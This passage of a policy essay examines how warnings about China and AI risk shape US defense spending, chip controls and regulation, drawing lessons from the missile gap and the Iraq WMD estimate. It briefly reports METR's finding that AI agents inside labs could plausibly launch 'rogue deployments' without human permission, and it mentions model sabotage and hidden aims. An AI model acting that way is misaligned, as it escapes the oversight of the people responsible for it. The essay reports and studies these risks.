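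Most of the drone money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had that year. The group replaced Replicator, a program to field thousands of drones quickly, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Officials announcing Replicator in 2023 said it would offset China's advantage in numbers. A warning about China therefore started this spending, but only at a few hundred million dollars a year.

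Congress was unwilling to pass a reconciliation bill. In June Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would not be one, Defense Daily reported. The two committees that write defense policy left the $350 billion out of their bills, according to Federal Budget IQ. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for drones in October (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any such bill would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget (Newsroom America (2026), in *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

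The House Appropriations Committee offered the autonomous warfare group $1 billion, less than 2 percent of its request, and gave $1.4 billion to a separate task force on stopping small drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* is more generous, putting nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. But $9.4 billion of that is for the Golden Dome missile defense, and some of the rest is for munitions. Even if everything except the Golden Dome money had gone to drones and AI, it would have covered less than three-fifths of the $102.5 billion.

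The committees' figures may understate what the Pentagon will spend on drones. In June its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the extra money the department would consider giving up some of its most expensive conventional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

The Senate's new version of the regular defense bill was still about 28 percent larger than the previous year's bill, which came to $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among four "increasingly aligned adversaries", ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also says that military operations in 2026 had exposed how few munitions the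 country had in stock. War had also led to a larger defense budget in 1950, but that money paid for the program NSC 68 had proposed, whereas in 2026 wars competed with the AI program for money.

In 2026 the administration asked for the money and Congress held back, almost the reverse of 1956, when senators voted the Air Force more money than Eisenhower wanted.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media. Its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)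 notes that he gave no details of its powers, actions or oversight. He also announced no budget for it.

The task force has a wider membership than a program to win a race would need. Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and companies that run critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

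Clayton, the intelligence director, oversees the agencies that estimate how strong Chinese AI is and now also leads an effort to stay ahead of it. Air Force intelligence had a similar conflict of interest in the 1950s, when it counted Soviet missiles for a service that wanted more of its own. There is no sign so far that Clayton's new role has affected an estimate, and the other agencies could still dissent.

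Kennedy said the United States was falling behind, while Trump said in September that it was leading China and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. An incumbent has little reason to admit to a gap, but a leader who says his country is ahead can still argue against rules by warning that its lead over a rival will not last.

### What the companies told the government

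The White House invited public comments for the Action Plan in early 2025. In their responses, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both filings as examples of companies using a foreign rival to argue against regulation.

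OpenAI's warning had a factual basis, because 2030 is the date in China's 2017 plan. But the policies the company asked for would help its business whether or not China was racing. It wanted federal rules to override state AI laws, and it wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted work.

Anthropic's filing combined the two warnings. The company expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. It asked the government to test models for national security risks and tighten controls on chips, and it wanted the country to add 50 gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027, a huge investment in AI capabilities. AI has since advanced so quickly that the company's forecast of AI's abilities, which sounded extravagant at the time, is hard to call inflated.

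At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. That May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump pursued part of the same aim without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

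Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation makes sense as a security policy only if a country's lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a lot, and the gain in speed is worth more than the lost safety. He thinks none of these is true. His best argument is that leads don't last. The gap between American and Chinese scores on a leading comparison had shrunk from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. A government that drops safety rules to get ahead would give up a lot for a few months' advantage.

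Someone who fears China could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because a country that slows down could also lose its position within months. Abiri's evidence about regulation and innovation comes mostly from environmental rules, which may not be a good guide to AI. The filings show how companies used the warnings, and the 99–1 vote shows that senators did not always find them persuasive.

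### Danger and rivalry in the same argument

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company with military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America must win the AI war." Two months later he published a paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

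Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a race for dominance endangers everyone. If a country loses control of its AI, every country suffers, and if it keeps control, its rivals may lose their independence. The paper therefore expects governments to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far, for example by hacking or even bombing a data center. It also recommends that the United States build its own advanced chips and adopt AI weapons. An official could use the warning about superintelligence to justify the weapons and chip factories while ignoring the advice about restraint.

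Some critics go further and say that warnings of danger led people to want the technology. The best evidence comes from the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The rival he named was an American company. He and Musk founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped the AI laboratory DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the 2015 email supports his account of OpenAI's origins.

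There is much less evidence that such warnings led governments to see AI as decisive. Governments could learn that from the AI systems themselves, without a theory of superintelligence. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player at Go, a board game with enormous prestige in China, and Beijing published its national AI plan two months later. That same year, the Pentagon began using AI to search drone video.

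### Why private money came

The $285.9 billion of private investment that Stanford counted was nearly three times what the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomy, and far more than Congress was willing to give it. Stanford's figure leaves out most of what the biggest technology companies spend on their own data centers. In early 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $650 billion or so that year on equipment and buildings, most of it for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects".

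Most of these investors expect a profit, and their spending may have little to do with warnings about China. Hendrycks and colleagues report that spending on training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade, so it was growing at this rate long before the commission called for a race to AGI. If the calls of 2024 and 2025 had caused the boom, spending should have grown faster after them. The steady doubling shows no such acceleration, though the trend is too rough to rule out a modest effect.

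Companies have also invested out of fear, mainly of one another. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". American intelligence officers had used the same reasoning about Soviet missiles, but Google mainly worried that other American companies would take its customers.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that warnings of extinction help to raise money too. On this account, the warnings make the product sound powerful and place the payoff so far in the future that nobody can check the promise. Investors can then see a risky investment as a duty to humanity, while regulators appear to lack the expertise to intervene. The study is theoretical, based on statements by the industry's leaders, and does not measure whether any investor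 paid more because of them. Its claim that the promises are nearly impossible to verify is also weaker now that AI companies sell products that customers can judge.

The companies do mention national security when they raise money. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, with plans to invest $500 billion in data centers, they said it would "secure American leadership in AI". The money was private, but the government could help with permits, land and electricity, and a company that describes its data center as a national asset has a stronger case for getting that help. Warnings about China have probably mattered more by strengthening that case than through direct appropriations.

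### Money and rules for safety

Warnings about AI's dangers have also led governments to spend on safety. Britain set up a task force on advanced AI in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The task force became the institute that tested Chinese models for hacking skill, and its budget has since been about £66 million a year. The United States founded a safety institute in November 2023, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024.

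| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private investment in American AI, one year | $285.9 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomy, fiscal 2027 | $102.5 billion |
| House committee's offer to the autonomous warfare group | $1 billion |
| First awards under the Genesis Mission | $0.32 billion |
| Britain's institute, one year | About $0.09 billion |
| American safety institute, fiscal 2024 | Up to $0.01 billion |

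American private investment was therefore nearly three thousand times the two institutes' combined budgets. This comparison overstates the imbalance somewhat, because AI companies also fund safety research and do not publish what they spend on it.

The American institute's purpose changed along with the politics. In early 2025 the government's cost-cutting office targeted all probationary employees for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues say this group included most federal staff working on AI, including those working on safety. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials had created it because of warnings about danger, but within two years the renamed center was also measuring how far DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, was behind American models.

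Europe has the strongest rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models in 2023, during the public alarm that followed ChatGPT's release. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning a society-wide danger. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, partly because European governments and companies feared falling behind.

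The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over possible breaches of consumer protection law. That October, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies had disclosed some of the safety incidents in question themselves. A company that warns about its own products therefore gains publicity but also risks investigation.

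### Does talk of a race change minds?

In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, so the poll cannot show whether the argument about a race would have changed anyone's answer.

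*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* describes something closer to an experiment, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018 with 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read an argument for staying ahead, others read about the risk of war or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read nothing more. Everyone rated their agreement with two statements. One favored more American investment in military AI even if it worsened the race, and the other favored cooperation with China even if the United States lost some advantages.

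The two researchers had written the statements as opposites, but respondents who agreed with one were almost as likely as anyone else to agree with the other. This suggests that a politician can raise support for AI weapons without reducing support for cooperation, and that a poll on only one of the questions is a poor guide to what people would choose. The study did not ask about regulation, and in 2018 few respondents had used anything like today's AI. There is still very little experimental evidence on whether warnings about China make people accept fewer safety rules.

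### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The answer depends partly on whether "China" means the government or its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described superintelligence as his company's eventual aim. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that Chinese figures had begun to discuss superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Such statements support Chorev and Predd's claim that Chinese companies are racing.

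The Chinese government's stated plans are about adopting AI. Its "AI Plus" program of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, much as Kyle Chan later described to Congress. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would make little sense if China were seeking a monopoly on a decisive weapon. A government could still hide a crash program behind such plans, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program.

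In mid-2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach up to $98 billion that year, including about $56 billion from the government. If the bank was right, the Chinese state was paying for a much larger share of its country's AI spending than the American government was. The Chinese total was still about a third of what private investors put into American AI, though the two figures are not quite comparable. State spending on this scale is evidence that Beijing considers AI important, but it could reflect either a race to superintelligence or ordinary industrial policy, which China has also applied to solar panels and electric cars.

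Rendall and colleagues warn that China might begin to race because Americans insist that it already is. They mostly infer this from how rivals behave. The US chip controls are a better test because Chinese officials could see them and respond.

### Chip controls

American officials have also used warnings about China to justify denying it technology. In March 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Schmidt warned that China could overtake the United States and recommended keeping Chinese chipmaking at least two generations behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials said China was using such chips to modernize its armed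 forces.

Export controls on chips cost American companies money, unlike a new bomber program. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, took a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025 after the government restricted exports of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the race to argue for more sales to China. He said that controls would push Chinese customers toward Chinese chips, and told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China can therefore both cite the risk of losing the race.

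The controls slowed some Chinese companies. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His company still produced models that trailed the best American ones by months, though the gap might have been smaller without the controls.

On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened the controls, and the next day China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In July 2025, when the US government let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

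American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the US government is not fully committed to a race either. The government has since tightened other controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

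It is harder to say whether the controls led China to spend more on its own chips, because its spending was already rising. Its main state fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, a 47 percent increase, before the United States restricted AI chips. In May 2024, a year and a half after the controls began, it raised 344 billion (about $47.5 billion), a 69 percent increase. Some of that acceleration is probably a response to the controls, but Beijing had already wanted to be independent of foreign chips for years.

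## How can a warning be made harder to turn into a case for building faster?

American intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to write warnings that readers cannot easily misuse. They have included dissents in their reports, set up competing teams, given fixed meanings to words like "probably" and checked old forecasts against what happened. They had tried all of these methods, with mixed results, before they badly misjudged Iraq in 2002.

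### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorize war, the agencies judged in an NIE that Iraq had biological weapons and probably at least 100 metric tons of chemical weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear program since 1991.

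The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that investigated the failure, reported in its *Case Study* that the analysts began with a reasonable suspicion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had hidden weapons programs from inspectors. But the suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to want proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When Iraqi officials said that some aluminum tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, even though the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Nearly all the reports of mobile biological laboratories came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made them up. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments.

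A week before the vote, the CIA released a public white paper based on the estimate. It was more alarming than the version the president received. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports what the Senate Intelligence Committee found when it later compared the two.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tons |
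| Chemical production | "We assess" that Iraq has restarted it | Iraq has restarted it |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | No mention of the disagreement |
| Ways to deliver biological weapons | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert agents | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Officials told the committee's staff that they had cut "we assess" for style, and nobody could say who had added the reference to the homeland. The committee's vice chairman observed that all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, concluded that the intelligence agencies themselves had misrepresented their findings. The white paper was threat inflation under the definition used here, because the drafters knew of the doubts and left them out. The classified estimate was a more mixed case.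 The commission thought the analysts could not fairly have been expected to be right, but could have seen at the time that their evidence was weak.

### Printed dissents

Several agencies dissented in the Iraq estimate, and they were right on the points they disputed. FAS, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) includes the State Department's view that there was no compelling case for a full Iraqi nuclear program. The Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's new drone was too small to be mainly a biological weapon.

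Few members of Congress saw these objections. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Brooks Jackson cites congressional aides who said that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary, though 22 later said they had. Senator Bob Graham read the whole estimate and voted against the war. Jackson doubts that many others would have done the same, since even the State Department thought Iraq was making some effort to get nuclear weapons. The agencies also agreed that Iraq had chemical weapons, one of the main errors, so a reader would have found no dissent on that point. Cold War officials had likewise sidelined the Army's and Navy's lower missile counts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

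The closest equivalent in AI is a published outside review. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of people who used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a major field. It published its original review together with an updated one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, so anyone can see what the company first claimed, whereas voters in 1960 could not read the Army's footnotes.

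### Competing teams

Team B, the panel of skeptics that reviewed the CIA's Soviet estimates in 1976, shows the risk of choosing a rival team for its opinions. The Iraq analysts, by contrast, had grown lax about giving a separate group different assumptions to work from, according to the Arms Control Association's account of the commission's findings.

Several organizations measure the AI gap independently, and nobody chose them for their views on China. Their disagreements are useful because a reader can trace them to different tests. Epoch AI also publishes a range around each score on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June. The range for the OpenAI model ran from about 159 to 165, which includes Anthropic's score, so the results could not show that Anthropic had taken the lead.

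Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to study. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models and the models' private reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. This separates a plausible danger fairly well from a worse one that the evidence ruled out, although METR's summary gives no probability for either.

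METR was also unusually frank about its own conflicts of interest. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have quit partway through without METR disclosing it. METR said that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its own risk staff. Using several organizations should help, because a company would find it harder to fall out with all of them.

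### Words and numbers

In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he was trying to convey an exact judgment, but the officials who had agreed on the phrase meant anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main publications, according to the CIA's journal, but US intelligence agencies did not adopt a common numerical scale until much later.

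A 2004 law, passed after the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq failure, required standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set them in 2007 and revised them in 2015. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It has a scale of seven steps:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
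| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. For example, someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. This requirement has worked less well. The National Intelligence University found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them.

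The scale would not have corrected the Iraq estimate. Laurence Silberman, who helped lead the commission, criticized the leap from Saddam's past behavior to "90 percent certainty", so analysts using the scale would probably have written "very likely". But officials would have had more trouble restating a printed percentage as fact for "stylistic" reasons.

AI companies have no common scale for stating likelihood. METR (2025) summarized an earlier Anthropic report as arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible". A reader could take that to mean one in fifty or one in a million. Directive 203 would not help much, because its scale doesn't go below 1 percent. When the possible harm is as large as human extinction, the difference between one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand matters a great deal, so the writer needs to give a number, or a range if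 they can't honestly give a single number.

A worst case needs its probability in the same sentence, since a speaker can easily leave out the next one. Stating the best estimate and the worst case separately, as the Defense Department began to do with Soviet missiles in 1960, is not enough. The Iraq estimate separated them well. It judged that without foreign fissile material, Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until 2007 to 2009. In a "much less likely" case, Iraq could make the material itself by 2005 to 2007, and if it got the material from abroad, it could have a bomb within a year. In October 2002, President Bush told the public about the shortest period.

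### Scoring forecasts

The CIA's reviews of 1976 and 1989 caught errors, but the second came after most of the Reagan build-up. Simple arithmetic could have raised suspicion sooner. If a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that eight in a row miss in the same direction is one in 128. Successive forecasts share assumptions, so a single mistake could cause a long run of misses, but a reviewer would want to find that mistake too.

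Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones and requires regular reviews of their work, but it does not require anyone to keep a running score of forecasts. In the Iraq case, nobody even had to recall the reports of a source whom the agencies had already identified as a fabricator, so he still contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

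AI forecasts are easier to score when they name a test and a date, as State of AI's forecast about a Chinese laboratory does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers who expect AI to change society more slowly than its abilities improve, have set a similar test for their own view. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote in their first trials, and they plan to repeat the trials as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the researchers' own published results will count against their view.

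### Stating the action

Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape a judgment to support a policy. This makes sense for intelligence officers, because a president who suspects that they want a new bomber will discount their estimate. But the rule leaves the choice of response to whoever quotes the warning first, and in the 1950s that was often a general or a senator promoting a program.

People who warn about AI can name the response they want. It also helps to say which responses the warning does not support and at what probability the advice would change. Officials can still ignore the advice, as they could with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's call for both restraint and more chip factories, but critics can then point to what the writers recommended. Readers may suspect that the writers chose the probability estimate to fit the recommendation. Declaring interests and letting someone else check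 the estimate would partly address that suspicion.

### Three proposals that do not depend on winning

Resilience means preparing society to absorb attacks and accidents. A warning that leads to resilience is hard to use as an argument for building faster, because measures such as securing hospital computers help whether the best model is American or Chinese. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that works no matter who built the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* favors resilience measures because they do not require the government to restrict what companies release.

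AI companies would therefore gain from this proposal, as would firms that sell security and Kapoor and his colleagues, who used the same article to announce their own research organization. Resilience would also be less effective against an AI system that had escaped human control and could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them. Some of the money could also be spent on AI capabilities. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, protecting public services and "AI-powered cyber defences".

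Pacing would directly slow the most advanced AI development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on their models and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One suggested measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts the next word of text in the first stage of training. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. A model that typically gives the right word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A company might promise, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 5 until it could reliably catch a model that was hiding its aims.

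Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's own loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. A cap on computing power wouldn't limit abilities tightly either, because better methods let a company train a stronger model with the same computing power. Anthropic also proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

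A limit of this kind would bind the leaders first, so companies behind them, including Chinese ones, would catch up until they reached it. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if everyone joined, because each could slow down without losing customers to the other. They would also gain influence over any later law by writing the first limits. Pachocki suggested that companies could adopt the limits individually, which makes it easy to start but also lets any company stop just as easily.

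The third proposal came from the British government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Governments would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must report risks and incidents, that independent experts must check them, and that AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The evidence behind the warning included a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations"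 and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

The institute would gain the most, since its standards would be the starting point for the talks and it has offered to test companies' models. Companies operating in Britain would gain time, because the government wants an international agreement before it passes its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs the United States and China. The arms treaties of 1963 and 1972 worked partly because each side could check on the other, so the compact's rules on reporting and independent checks may matter more than its principle that humans must stay in control. The compact does not limit speed, but those rules would make a later limit possible.

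### A rewritten warning

A politician might say, "China has caught up with us in AI, and its models could soon shut down our hospitals. America must build faster." A version that is harder to misuse might read as follows, with real test results and illustrative probabilities.

> By the end of July 2027, a Chinese model that anyone can download will likely (55 to 80 percent) match the hacking skill of the best American models on sale in December 2026. There is a 5 to 20 percent chance that it will beat the best American models on sale in July 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that downloadable models trailed private ones in hacking skill by four to seven months. We have moderate confidence in this evidence because it covers only released models and simulated attacks. Nobody has measured whether such a model could shut down a hospital. One analyst puts the chance of a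 match at 20 to 45 percent. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Hospitals should fix known weaknesses by next summer, and their security staff should get early access to the best models. This estimate is not a reason to train more powerful models faster. The institute that wrote it receives government money to test AI, and will publish the outcome in August 2027.

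The politician's claim that China has caught up becomes an unlikely worst case. The recommendation follows from the danger, because a criminal who has downloaded a Chinese model still has it no matter how far ahead American companies get. Better American models could help hospitals find their weaknesses before criminals do, but only if hospitals can use the models and have the staff to fix what they find.

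The disagreement also does not affect the advice. Suppose a wave of attacks would do ten times as much damage as the repairs cost, and the repairs would prevent half of that damage. The repairs are then worth paying for if the chance of the attacks is above 20 percent. If the arrival of such a model would bring the attacks, both the main estimate and the dissent reach that threshold. Deciding whether to race would take a much harder calculation, because racing might also raise the risk of losing control.

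In August 2027 anyone could score the forecast. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the main estimate was 70 percent, the dissent was 30 percent and the model matched, they would score 0.09 and 0.49. If it did not match, the scores would be reversed. One result proves little, but after twenty or thirty such forecasts a reader would know whose estimates to trust.

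### What careful warnings cost

The rewritten warning is more than six times as long as the original, and a busy official may not finish it. The commission on Iraq found that the short articles in the president's daily briefing left little room for doubt and their headlines left none. Chorev and Predd, who want governments to plan for bad AI outcomes, could object that officials who wait for a well-supported probability may run out of time to prepare. A warning sometimes has to be short, but its author can still put the number and the recommended action in the first sentence.

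Secrecy is harder to get around. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but a company with something to hide would give the same one. METR could at least say that the missing evidence mattered and publish its overall conclusions about risk. When the Gaither report leaked in 1957, Eisenhower would not even reveal that the U-2 photographs existed.

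Discouraging alarm can also lead to estimates that are too low. After the missile gap turned out not to exist, the agencies underestimated the Soviet missile force four years in a row. With Iraq, the underestimate came first. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected, and the embarrassment influenced their judgments for years before 2002. Directive 203 seems to address this danger, since it tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Recent forecasts of AI test scores have also mostly been too low, and a rule that demanded evidence only for alarming claims would have made them worse. A claim that a Chinese model is a year behind therefore needs a date, a probability and any dissenting view as much as a claim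 that it is about to take the lead.
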